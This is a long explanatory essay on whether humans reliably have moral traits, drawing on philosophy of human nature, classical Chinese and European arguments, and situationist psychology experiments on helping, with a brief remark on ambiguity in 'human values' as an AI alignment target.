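# Do humans reliably have the moral traits attributed to human nature?

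## What does it mean to say that a moral trait belongs to human nature?

Human nature is the set of traits that people have, or typically have, as members of their species. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what qualifies a trait for this set, and some think the set does not exist. A moral trait is a disposition to notice, feel, judge or act in morally good ways. Common examples are honesty, fairness, compassion and reluctance to do harm. Many people believe that such traits belong to human nature, so that kindness comes naturally and cruelty needs a special explanation. The phrase "human nature" has several meanings, so we have to settle on one before we can check this belief against evidence.

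*What Is Human Nature For?* (Ramsey 2017) opens with the story of Jacklyn Lucas, a US marine at Iwo Jima in the Second World War. When two grenades landed near him and three other marines, Lucas dived onto one and pulled the other under his body. His companions escaped serious injury, but Lucas was so badly wounded that they left him for dead, though he survived. One reader might take his act as evidence that human nature is good. Another might answer that it amazes people precisely because humans are naturally greedy and violent, and Lucas briefly overcame that nature. Grant Ramsey, a philosopher of biology, notes that people want the idea of human nature both to describe what humans are like and to guide how they should live. He doubts that a single concept can do both.

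The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* distinguishes five meanings of the term that come from Greek philosophy or its medieval readers. "Human nature" has meant whatever in people does not result from human intention or culture; the inner blueprint that guides a person's development; the mature form that this development leads to; the form that people ought to reach; and the property that makes something a human being.

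### An essence, and Hull's argument that there is none

On the most demanding account, human nature is an essence, meaning a characteristic that all and only humans have and that explains why they are as they are. This account is modelled on chemistry, where every atom with 79 protons is gold, nothing else is gold, and the number of protons explains gold's colour. If conscience were part of the human essence, a person without a conscience would not be human.

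David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1986 that evolution rules such essences out. An animal belongs to its species because of its descent, so a hairless or one-eyed fox is still a fox. Members of a species also vary genetically. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer note in *Recent Work on Human Nature* (2014) that no single gene is common to all the members of a species and to them alone. Hull allowed that a species might have some trait that all its members and no others possess, but he thought such cases rare and temporary. He took natures to be essences and concluded that, because the human species has no essence, there is no human nature. He was also suspicious of the moral uses of the idea, and wondered why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights.

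The argument works against essences. Common descent already explains why humans resemble one another, without the hidden essence that a few philosophers still infer from the resemblance. The argument's weak point is the premise that a nature has to be an essence. Some of Hull's successors would drop the term "human nature" altogether. Kronfeldner and colleagues consider this defeatist, since psychology, anthropology and economics all generalise about human beings and seem to need some notion of what they are generalising about. Whatever happens to the term, no moral trait is a condition of being human, so a person who feels no remorse is as human as anyone else.

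### What most people have, and when they show it

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, keeps the term "human nature" but rejects the idea that it is an essence. On this account, a trait belongs to human nature if most humans have it and evolution explains why they do. Walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise and the capacity to speak all qualify, even though some people lack them. A child who never hears language will not learn to speak, and some people with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, do not startle. The belief that water is wet is also common, but it does not qualify because people learn it from experience.

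Machery answers the objection that evolution contributes to everything people do by pointing out that only some traits are modifications of older ones. Human shame is probably a modified version of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes. The belief that water is wet isn't a modification of an older trait, even though learning it takes an evolved sense of touch.

On Machery's account, a trait that 55 percent of people had would meet the first condition, so a trait can belong to human nature even if a very large minority lack it. The account also doesn't require these traits to be good, so human nature could include both kindness and prejudice. Machery says there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to human nature, and one of his examples of a trait that might belong is bias against outsiders.

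Ramsey objects to both conditions. The majority rule excludes menopause because only women go through it, yet it is one of the more curious facts about the species. Ramsey also doubts that anyone can sort traits into evolved and learned ones, since every trait develops from inheritance and environment together. Ramsey's alternative, in *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, starts with all the different lives a single person could have led. Traits follow patterns across those lives. For example, exposure to spoken English comes before fluency in it, and having a child comes before producing milk. Ramsey defines human nature as the pattern in which traits cluster across the possible lives of everyone now living.

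Two numbers describe any link in the pattern between an earlier condition A and a later trait C. The pervasiveness of A is the share of lives in which A occurs, p = P(A). The robustness of the link is the share of those lives in which C follows, r = P(C | A). Very few people both lack the gene for a certain enzyme and eat food containing the amino acid phenylalanine, but people with this combination develop the disease phenylketonuria, so p is tiny and r is high. Drinking alcohol is common and raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but most drinkers never get it, so p is high and r is low. Narrowing the condition, say to heavy drinking combined with smoking, usually raises r and lowers p.

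Ramsey would therefore replace "it is natural to C" with "it is natural for As to C." In an invented example, 90 people in 100 at some time come across an injured stranger, and 54 of those 90 stop to help. Then p, the share of people who meet the condition, is 0.9, and r, the share of those who help, is 0.6. If only 40 people met the stranger when they were in no hurry and nobody else was near, and 34 of them helped, then p for that narrower condition is 0.4 and r is 0.85. "Helping is natural" becomes a claim about which people help, in which circumstances, and how often. The drawback is that the pattern includes everything people do, even torture, under its own conditions. On this account, the statement that compassion is part of human nature is almost uninformative without the numbers.

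### A trait can be natural to a kind whose members lack it

The British moral philosopher Philippa Foot took a quite different approach, looking for the basis of morality in the way people talk about living things. Decades earlier, as she returned to Oxford in 1945, news of the concentration camps had convinced her that morality could not be a mere expression of attitudes. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a conversation recorded by Voorhoeve (2009), she discusses the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth", which her former student Michael Thompson took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Very few humans have 32 teeth, so the sentence cannot mean that all or most do, but it plainly means more than that some do. Foot concluded that it belongs to a logical category of its own.

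Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, explains the category with an imaginary jellyfish. A diver who knows jellyfish well finds an odd one on a distant reef, with short tentacles and a thin, spreading bell, and takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species, the cross jelly. Then the diver finds more like it, including a second reef full of them miles away. They belong to a new species, the umbrella jelly, and the diver starts to write a monograph on it. The diver will write that "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles", though 144 may not even be the average. The diver will also write that the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into an adult, though nearly all the eggs die first. If any sizable share of them developed as the monograph describes, the sea would fill with jellyfish within a few generations.

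Thompson calls such sentences natural historical judgments. They describe a form of life and supply a standard for the individuals that bear it. The first specimen was sound as an umbrella jelly, though it would have been severely deformed as a cross jelly. With the monograph, the diver can also say that one jelly has lost a tentacle and that another's bell contracts badly.

A departure from the description is a defect only if it affects a feature that has a role in the life of the kind. Foot told Voorhoeve that a peacock needs the colour in its tail to win a mate, but that the small blue patch on a blue tit has no such role as far as she knew, so a blue tit without one is merely unusual. She applied the same pattern to character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she held that vices are natural defects of the will, failures to respond to reasons that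 a human being ought to respond to, and that people may be blamed for them, though not for a missing tooth. Levy (2009) reports in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* that she said, with Peter Geach, that humans need virtues as bees need stings. Rosalind Hursthouse gives her own version in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), where she judges character by how well it serves four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, the pleasures and freedom from pain characteristic of the kind, and the good functioning of the social group. Foot was warier of biology. She wrote that infertility is a defect in a human being, but that a choice to remain childless need not be.

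Critics reply that evolutionary biology has no concept of a form that members of a species ought to reach. Hursthouse answers that botanists and students of animal behaviour routinely describe specimens as characteristic or defective, and that ethics concerns humans roughly as they are now. Thompson argues that people already rely on a notion of the human life form when they think of themselves as breathing or in pain, before they bring in any biology. Some critics think this looks like folk biology, the same habit of mind that leads people to see essences in races and sexes.

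A harder problem for the Aristotelian account is deciding which traits belong to human nature. "Humans keep their promises" describes how people live, but so does "humans break their promises when it benefits them and nobody is looking". Treating the first as human nature and the second as a defect requires a prior view about which human lives go well. Martha Nussbaum, who defends a related position, accepts this and builds her concept of human nature out of ethical judgment from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is then unclear what the concept contributes. The Aristotelian account may still be right about what makes people good, but it does not help predict how they will behave.

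### One sentence, four claims

"Humans are compassionate" can have any of these meanings, and different evidence counts against each. Compassion here means concern for another's welfare that motivates helping.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every human being is compassionate | One person who is not |
| Statistical | Most people, or some stated share, are compassionate | A sound measure that finds compassion in fewer people, in a sample that represents the population |
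| Generic | Compassion belongs to the way human beings live | Good reason to think that compassion has no characteristic role in human life; exceptions and low counts are not enough |
| Normative | Human beings should be compassionate | An argument that compassion is not worth having, or that people are incapable of it; no tally of conduct is enough |

The claim that every human has a moral trait such as compassion is false, if only because newborns don't have it. The claim that most humans have it is plausible but incomplete until someone specifies what counts as compassion, how much of it is enough, and toward whom. Most people probably feel for a crying infant, but it doesn't follow that most would give up a month's pay for a stranger.

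Generic statements, which are claims about a kind that tolerate exceptions, are the easiest to misuse. Thompson's natural historical judgments are a special sort, tied to how the parts of a form of life fit together, and everyday generics are looser still. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, though drakes do not. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, though the great majority of mosquitoes don't carry it. By that standard, "humans are cruel" may be just as true as "humans are compassionate". Speakers go wrong when they switch between the generic and statistical readings. A speaker who says "humans are compassionate" can fairly treat a torturer as an exception. But if the same speaker then uses the sentence to predict how a crowd or a prison guard will behave, the prediction needs the support of a statistical claim, which nobody has offered.

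### Which traits people have in mind

From 2005 on, the psychologist Nick Haslam and colleagues asked ordinary people how far various personality traits are part of human nature and, separately, how far they are unique to humans. The traits that people judged part of human nature centred on warmth, emotional responsiveness and curiosity, but also included jealousy and impatience. The traits that they judged unique to humans centred on civility, refinement, rationality and moral sensibility.

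People generally see warmth as natural and morality in the stricter sense as more of an achievement. A person who hears that humans are naturally good may be thinking of friendliness and have no view about promise-keeping. These findings are about what people believe, and people could be wrong about their own species. Haslam's work has also dealt with how readily people deny such traits to members of other groups.

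### Capacity, disposition, conduct, and four tests

Suppose a woman on her way to work passes a man slumped in a doorway. She has the capacity to feel concern for him and to stop. She also has a disposition to stop, meaning that she tends to do so when the occasion arises, and on most days she would. Her conduct is what she actually does, and today she is late and walks on.

Doing something proves that a person has the capacity to do it, but having the capacity implies very little about how often they do it. Lucas's act proves that at least one human being was able to give himself up for others. It does not show that he tended to do such things, still less that people in general do. Similarly, nearly everyone is able to tell the truth, but that leaves open how often they tell it. When Machery puts speech on his list, he means the capacity to speak, and much of the case for a moral human nature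 likewise establishes capacities. Capacities are the easiest part of that case to establish, but a person deciding whether to trust a stranger wants to know about dispositions.

A disposition can be more or less reliable, and four tests bring out how much:

- **Across people.** How many have the trait, and how much does its strength vary among those who do?
- **Across situations.** Does someone who is honest about money stay honest in an exam, in a marriage, in a hurry, or alone?
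- **Toward all its possible recipients.** Does the trait reach strangers, foreigners, enemies and animals, or only family and friends?
- **Under cost or pressure.** Does it survive when it costs money or safety, or when a superior or a crowd pushes the other way?

In Ramsey's terms, each test changes the people or the condition A to see how r changes. A trait can do well on one test and badly on another. Parents' love for their children is very common and persists even when it requires enormous sacrifice, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how they will treat other people's children. Lucas accepted about the greatest sacrifice a person can make for his comrades, in a battle where his job was to kill the men on the other side.

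The same questions come up in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims or values they should. Much of that work now concerns large language models, which a developer first trains to predict text, most of it written by people, and then trains further to answer and act as the developer wants. Developers need an alignment target, meaning something for the system to follow, and a common suggestion is "human values". The phrase is as ambiguous as "humans are compassionate". It may refer to what people do, what they prefer, or the ideals they hold and often fall short of. If the target is what people do, a system that matched it perfectly would be honest about as often as people are, with the same people, and would give way under the same pressures. Whether anyone should want such a system depends on how people score on the four tests.

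## What are the classical arguments that people are good, or bad, by nature?

Long before anyone ran an experiment on moral conduct, philosophers in China and Europe argued about what people would be like without training, laws or society. Their arguments are more careful than the usual summary, in which Mencius thought people good by nature, Xunzi thought them bad, and Rousseau and Hobbes had the same disagreement two thousand years later. Most of the arguments imply something about conduct that an observer could check.

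### The child at the well

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, lived at a time when the Chinese states were almost constantly at war. He asked his listeners to imagine a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. In Eno's translation, *Mencius* (2016), the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who suddenly saw the child would feel fright and dismay.
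2. The feeling would not come from a wish to please the child's parents, a wish for the neighbours' praise, or a dislike of the child's screams.
3. So everyone has some concern for others that serves no private end.
4. That concern is the beginning of benevolence, and it can grow into the full virtue.

Because the danger is sudden, the onlooker has no time to work out what they might gain from a rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius*, Mencius used the example to answer Yang Zhu, who probably taught that nothing is more natural to people than looking after themselves. Mencius named three more beginnings, which translators call seeds or sprouts: shame, deference, and a sense of right and wrong.

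Eno stresses that the passage about the child concerns how people would react, not what they would do. Mencius knew that people act on such reactions in some cases and not in others. He reminded one king that the king had spared a frightened ox on its way to slaughter while ruining his own subjects with wars and taxes. He also observed that even a beggar would refuse life-saving food that someone had trampled on, yet people accept an enormous official salary without asking whether it is proper.

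Mencius blamed circumstances for much of this. He said that most young men behave well in years of good harvests and most turn vicious in bad years, though their endowment is the same. He compared a wicked person to Ox Mountain, a once wooded hill outside a large city. Axes and then grazing animals had stripped it, and visitors assumed that it had always been bare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mencius and his contemporaries used a thing's "nature" to mean what it will develop into in a healthy environment. Most individuals may never develop that far, as with Thompson's jellyfish.

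This definition lets Mencius answer the objection that many people are bad, but his theory would be circular if a healthy environment just meant one that makes people good. He avoids this by specifying in advance what people need: enough food, freedom from fear, and moral instruction, plus a good deal of personal effort for anyone who hopes to become a sage. The theory then predicts that most people who have food, safety and instruction will behave decently. His argument is weaker when he adds that anyone without compassion is not a person, because this makes compassion universal by definition without showing how many of those we ordinarily call people have it.

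### Crooked wood

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, attacked Mencius by name in *The Nature of Man is Evil*. He counts as human nature only what people cannot learn or work for. He says people are born wanting gain, prone to envy and full of appetites, and that if they follow these desires they end up fighting and robbing one another. Good manners require them to act against their desires, as when a hungry man lets his elders eat first or a tired son takes over his father's work. Xunzi concludes that goodness must come from teachers, rules and deliberate effort, which shape people as steam and pressure straighten crooked wood. As a test, he proposes taking away rulers, laws and punishments, and predicts that the strong would rob the weak at once and the whole country would fall into disorder.

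"Evil" is too strong a translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, the Chinese word is closer to "detestable", some scholars prefer "bad", and a few doubt that Xunzi wrote the chapter.

Xunzi's example of the hungry man shows that courtesy sometimes opposes appetite, but not that people are born with only appetite. A mother who feeds her child before herself also goes hungry, and most people would not attribute that to teaching. Xunzi himself defended three years of mourning for a parent because the pain goes deep and heals slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people have no natural attachments. Li, in *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness*, considers how goodness could have started among people whose nature was bad, since Xunzi did not believe that it came from a god. Part of Xunzi's answer was that the ancient sages' rules worked because they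 suited distinctions people naturally make, such as between old and young, so even on his account training depends on something already in people.

Mencius and Xunzi also used the word "nature" differently. Mencius meant what people become under the right conditions, and Xunzi meant what they have at birth. Both believed that anyone could become good. Xunzi said that the man in the street could become a Yu, one of the legendary sage kings, because he can already understand what a father and a son owe each other. Mencius, when a disciple pressed him, explained that by "good" he meant that people can become good. Their claims could both be true, since Mencius held that people have a capacity for goodness and some feelings that incline them toward it, while Xunzi denied that they are disposed to behave well without training.

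Some scholars suspect that this settles the quarrel too easily. In a blog post, *Xunzi and Mencius Meld*, the philosopher Manyul Im suggested that Mencius thought people hardly needed moral training, as long as rulers provided a stable livelihood and nobody interfered with people's growth. Otherwise, Im argued, Xunzi would have had little to object to. But Mencius also said that people with food and warm clothes but no instruction come close to being animals, which is hard to reconcile with Im's reading.

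Mencius and Xunzi differ more clearly over the kind of training people need. When a rival philosopher, Gaozi, compared making people good to carving cups from a willow, Mencius asked whether people must also be hacked into shape. He wanted them to look inward and extend feelings they already had. Xunzi, who compared training people to steaming wood and bending it straight, accepted imposing a shape from outside.

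### Life without a common power

Thomas Hobbes proposed much the same test as Xunzi while civil war was dividing England. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of allies, so nobody's strength makes them safe. People also compete for scarce goods. Where no government protects them, he says, each person has a right to everything, even other people's bodies, and must rely on his own strength as a precaution against everyone else. The result is a state of war, in which people are ready to fight even when no battle is going on. Hobbes concludes that people can escape this state only by setting up a common power strong enough to protect everyone.

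Hobbes's argument depends much more on fear than on malice. Suppose that nine people in ten want only to be left alone, but nobody can tell who the tenth is. Each of the nine has a reason to carry a weapon, which makes each of them look like the tenth to the others. Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* that his readers locked their doors at night even in a country with laws and officers, but he added that neither he nor they were accusing human nature. He wrote that the passions are in themselves no sin. James Fieser's overview, *Thomas Hobbes*, explains that in Hobbes's psychology the passions incline people to sociability as well as to conflict.

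Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever been in this condition at once, but he thought that many peoples in America were living in it. He knew of them only from reports, and he acknowledged that they had government within small families. That exception weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed, because if kinship can keep the peace without a state, perhaps custom, reputation and fear of losing friends can too. His conclusion depends on how widely they can keep the peace.

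### Does every act aim at the agent's own good?

Hobbes's argument doesn't require everyone to be selfish, but readers have often attributed psychological egoism to him, the view that every act ultimately aims at the agent's own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, few major philosophers have explicitly held this view, and Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are usually cited as examples. If the view is true, Mencius was wrong about the onlooker who sees a child about to fall into a well, because the onlooker's pity is really a form of self-interest.

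One common argument for egoism is that whenever I act, I act on my own motives. Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* refutes this argument by pointing out that whether my motives are selfish depends on what they aim at, not on whose they are.

People also feel good when they help, and egoists infer that they helped in order to feel good. Feinberg retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, riding in a coach, argued that all good deeds are selfish. He then stopped the coach to pull some piglets out of a swamp while their mother squealed. When his companion asked where the selfishness was, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on.

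The classic reply comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who published his sermons in 1726. In *Five Sermons*, he separates self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things outside oneself, such as food or another person's welfare. Happiness comes from getting what particular desires aim at, so people who wanted nothing except happiness would have no way of getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* gives the example that a person who enjoys playing hockey must already want to play. In the same way, if the piglets' rescue brought Lincoln peace of mind, he presumably cared what happened to them. His satisfaction followed from the act and need not have been its aim.

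Butler's reply defeats the inference from "it satisfied him" to "he did it for the satisfaction", and the crude theory that people want nothing but their own happiness. It does not prove that anyone is ever unselfish. Hunger and the desire for revenge are also particular desires with outside objects, and neither is kind. An egoist can therefore accept Butler's distinction and still maintain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that helpers want to be the ones who help for its own sake, perhaps because they enjoy the power. People may also want something external only as a means to something else. Lincoln may have wanted the piglets out of the mud only to stop the squealing.

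Mencius considered this last possibility and denied that the onlooker merely dislikes the child's screams. But he only asserted this, and reasoning about the concept of desire can't settle whether he was right. Psychologists have since tried to settle it by giving people an easy way to stop watching someone suffer and seeing who helps anyway. Egoists can invent a hidden reward for every case, including that of Jacklyn Lucas, the marine who threw himself on a grenade, but a theory that fits every possible act can't predict how people will behave.

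### Limited generosity and natural pity

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume rejects egoism, complaining that philosophers' accounts of human selfishness are as far from nature as the monsters in fables. He says that people rarely love any one person more than themselves, but that their kind affections, taken together, nearly always outweigh their selfish ones. As evidence he points to the head of a family, who controls all the money yet spends most of it on his wife and children.

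Hume thinks that almost everyone's selfish desires are stronger than their affection for any other individual, but weaker than all their affections for others combined. Suppose a man's selfish desires have a strength of 10, and his affection has a strength of 6 for his daughter, 5 for his wife, 2 for a friend and almost nothing for any stranger. His affections add up to about 13 and outweigh his selfishness, but a stranger would be unwise to rely on his kindness.

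Hume saw that this kind of generosity can cause a large society nearly as much trouble as selfishness, because people who love their families best will favour them at other people's expense. He argues that rules of property and justice arise from selfishness, limited generosity and scarcity. If people cared equally for everyone, or if there were plenty of everything, nobody would need such rules. The household budget is fairly weak evidence, since custom also expected a man to support his family. But the theory clearly predicts that kindness is strong toward a few people and drops sharply beyond them, and that honesty with strangers depends on conventions.

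Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that society had made people worse. In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, he imagined people before they had property or settled relations with one another. He thought Hobbes was wrong to give such people passions that only society produces. Rousseau believed they had a desire to preserve themselves and a natural pity that restrained it. He derived all the social virtues from this pity, describing generosity as compassion for the weak, clemency as compassion for the guilty, and friendship as lasting compassion for one person.

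Rousseau argues that reasoning weakens pity. A philosopher who hears a murder under his window can cover his ears and argue himself out of going down, while in a street brawl the market women pull the fighters apart. Rousseau offered his history as conjecture, and the scene at the window is satire, which makes it weak evidence. His claim that people are naturally good also needs a qualification, since he writes that people in the state of nature could be neither good nor bad because they had no moral relations or duties to one another. His natural man is harmless and easily moved, but has never made promises and so has had no chance to keep them.

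### A choice to put self-love first

In his 1792 essay on radical evil, Immanuel Kant argued, like Xunzi, that people are bad by nature, but he did not think that desires are bad. As *Kant on Evil* (2024) explains, he held that everyone has two kinds of incentive, morality and self-love, and that nobody can get rid of self-love. Good and bad people must therefore differ in which incentive they put first. A good person pursues happiness only as far as duty permits, while a bad person does their duty only as far as self-love permits. Kant thought that people put self-love first by default, and that each person is to blame for this because they do it freely. He called this evil "radical" because it lies at the root of character.

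This kind of evil can look respectable. In an earlier book, Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same honest price because it is good for business. His conduct is right and will stay right as long as honesty is profitable. In the essay, Kant recalls a member of the British Parliament who said that every man has his price. Kant thinks that if this is true, everyone is evil in his sense.

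Kant gave no formal proof, saying that the many sad examples of human conduct made one unnecessary. But no number of such examples can show that everyone has the bad ordering of motives, and Kant's own theory implies that conduct is a poor guide to motive. Scholars disagree about whether he had a better argument. The philosopher Allen Wood says that Kant regarded the thesis as unproven and offered it as an interpretation of original sin, useful for moral discipline.

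### Where the predictions part

All six philosophers allow that people can be kind but also expect a great deal of bad conduct. They disagree about what would make bad conduct more or less common.

Suppose that government disappears but food remains plentiful. Xunzi predicts robbery at once, and Hobbes predicts violence even among people who would prefer peace. Mencius would expect people who were brought up well to keep behaving decently for some time. Rousseau would expect pity to restrain people without any law, at least if society had not already spoiled them. If instead the government survives but the harvest fails, Mencius predicts that most young men will turn vicious. Xunzi has more faith in training, and says that a well-trained man lets others eat first even when he is hungry.

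Xunzi and Rousseau disagree about education. Xunzi expects people to improve with teachers, good company and long practice, while Rousseau expects refinement to make them colder. Both could be partly right if education makes people better at keeping rules but weakens their immediate reactions. Mencius and Xunzi disagree about what people are like before education. Mencius expects some concern for others to appear without teaching, which studies of infants can test.

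Hume differs from Mencius and Rousseau over strangers. Mencius's child at the well could be anybody's child, and Rousseau's market women need not know the men they separate, whereas Hume expects people to care little about anyone outside a small circle. The examples may describe different occasions. People may feel strong pity for a stranger they see in danger, but may give the same stranger nothing when they divide up the household's money.

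Mencius and Kant disagree about whether anyone can resist every temptation to do wrong. Mencius said that Confucius and two other sages would have refused to kill one innocent person even to gain the whole world, though he thought that very few people stay steady when they are hungry. If Kant is right that everyone is radically evil, and if that means everyone would give in to a large enough temptation, there are no such people. Observation could show how quickly most people give in as the temptation grows. Identifying a sage this way would be harder, because someone who has refused every offer so far might still accept a larger one.

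## Do people behave morally in the same way from one situation to the next?

Mencius thought that bad harvests could turn decent young men vicious. Twentieth-century psychologists reported that much smaller things, such as finding a coin in a phone booth or running a few minutes late, change how people treat one another. From the late 1990s, the American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research to argue that most people have neither virtues nor vices as Aristotle's followers understand them. They defended situationism, the view that circumstances explain moral conduct better than broad character traits do.

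### From trivial circumstances to missing virtues

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that Doris's argument is about what he calls global traits. A person with global honesty is consistently honest in the same kind of situation and also across very different situations, including some where honesty is difficult. Doris accepts that most people have "local" traits, such as honesty in shops, but denies that many have global ones. A man who never steals from shops but lies to his wife and pads his expense claims would have only the local trait.

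Harman and Doris made their case with compassion, because psychologists have studied helping far more than other kinds of moral conduct. It goes roughly like this:

1. A compassionate person reliably helps people in need, across many kinds of situation, and trivial circumstances do not stop them.
2. If most people were compassionate, most people in experiments on helping would behave this way.
3. In the experiments, trivial circumstances make a large difference to whether people help.
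4. So most people are not compassionate.

They expected research on other virtues to produce the same result, though Doris accepted that a few people might be truly virtuous or vicious.

Both philosophers thought that this conclusion damaged Aristotelian ethics. The most common reply is that Aristotle never thought most people were virtuous. He wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear the penalties. This reply may save the ethical theory, but anyone who gives it accepts that most people lack the virtues. Those who think most people do have the virtues must dispute an earlier step in the argument, most obviously the evidence for step 3.

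### Coins, hurry and a crash next door

The oldest evidence comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in a variety of settings. According to Darley and Batson's summary in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), a child who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and concluded that they did show a modest general tendency toward honesty.

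In a 1972 study, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public phone for some callers to find. Each caller then had a chance to help pick up dropped papers. Of those who had found a dime, 88% helped, compared with 4% of those who had not.

This result has not held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions replication problems, but also many other studies of mood and helping that found a similar pattern. Levin and Isen ran a follow-up in 1975 with dimes and apparently lost letters. When Weyant and Clark tried it in 1976, people who found a dime posted the letter no more often than people who didn't (*Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, in FORRT's online atlas of replications). Lefevor and Fowers (2016), in *Traits, Situational Factors, and Their Interactions as Explanations of Helping Behavior*, manipulated people's moods with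 false scores on a bogus intelligence test and then staged an accident with some pencils. Mood had no significant effect on how many pencils people helped to pick up, but scores on a measure of kindness predicted the number. Mood may well have some influence on helping, but the reported jump from 4% to 88% is too unreliable to support an argument.

Darley and Batson told students at Princeton Theological Seminary that they would record a short talk in the building next door. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim whom two religious officials have passed by. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some that the staff next door were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway,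 coughing and groaning.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who were late. Several times, a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

These percentages describe only 40 students. Working back from the published averages, 5 of 8 unhurried students helped, as did 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 late ones. If two more late students had stopped, the 10% would have been 30%. The small numbers also weaken the finding that the parable made no difference. Ten of the 19 students who were thinking about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. That gap is not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect. Hurry correlated with helping at −0.37, so it accounted for about 14% of the variation in who helped.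 Most of the variation had some other source, although the students' type of religiosity did not predict who stopped.

FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* lists 64 studies, but neither the seminarian experiment nor the original phone booth study is among them. Their absence isn't evidence against either, but it does mean that the seminarian finding, one of the best-known about kindness, depends largely on data collected over three days in December 1970.

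The bystander experiments have much stronger support. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, people sitting in a room heard a crash and a woman's scream from next door, followed by cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled the many studies that followed and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. They also found that the effect is weaker when the other bystanders are not strangers, and when they are ordinary participants rather than actors told to stay passive. Latané and Rodin used a passive stranger, so their 7% figure is close to the worst case.

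### Street fights on camera

Most bystander experiments don't measure whether a person in trouble will get help from anyone. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied this in *Would I be helped?* (2020), using 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, and on average 3.76 people did. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports that the rates were similar in all three countries. The recordings included incidents unknown to the police, which matters because police files omit fights that bystanders broke up before anyone reported them.

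But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an average of 16.29 bystanders were present. An average of 3.76 intervened, which suggests a rate of about 23%.

The camera evidence and the laboratory evidence are compatible. If each of n bystanders independently has a probability q of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If 16 people witness a fight and each has only a 7% chance of stepping in, as in Latané and Rodin's worst case, the victim still has a 69% chance of getting help. If each has a 23% chance, the victim's chance is about 98%. The rate in the recordings was somewhat lower than 98%, as we would expect if some crowds were much smaller than average or if bystanders took their cue from one another.

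So a victim in a busy street has good reason to hope for help, even though most people in the crowd will do nothing. Some of those who did nothing may have seen that three others were already pulling the fighters apart. The recordings correct the impression that crowds abandon people, but they don't refute the bystander effect, because they don't show whether the same people would have acted differently alone.

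### Does a change in the average mean that people lack traits?

The phone booth, seminarian and bystander experimenters each compared different people in different conditions and didn't observe the same person twice. Suppose Ann stops for a stranger 90% of the time when she has time to spare and 40% when she is late, and Ben's figures are 50% and 5%. Being late makes both of them much less likely to stop, but Ann is more helpful than Ben in either condition. Experimenters who tested each person only once would detect the effect of lateness but miss the stable difference between Ann and Ben.

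Harman and Doris can answer that compassion requires more than being kinder than Ben. If a virtue is a standard people have to meet, Ann falls short of it whenever she is late. Some of the dispute arises because psychologists who study personality usually ask whether people keep their rank relative to others, while philosophers who study virtue ask whether people do what they should.

Rachana Kamtekar objected in 2004 that situationists misunderstand character. In her view, they treat a trait as a tendency to perform one stereotyped kind of act, so that compassion means stopping for the man in the doorway. A virtue in the traditional sense is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, which requires good sense about what matters most. Someone with several goals may look inconsistent to an observer while following a sensible plan.

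Kamtekar's objection fits some of the seminarians. They were hurrying because the experimenter needed them somewhere, and several seemed anxious after walking past. Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain the failure to stop. They thought other students had been too rushed to see the scene as a moral decision. Kamtekar's view is a weaker defense of those students, because if virtue includes good judgment, it includes noticing a man groaning in a doorway.

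If the result is real, the phone callers who didn't help are even harder to excuse than the students in a hurry, because not finding a dime doesn't give anyone a competing duty. Measuring consistency by a person's own goals is also risky, since almost anyone can point to some goal that their conduct served. The man in the doorway needs people to stop, even if walking past him is consistent with their own goals.

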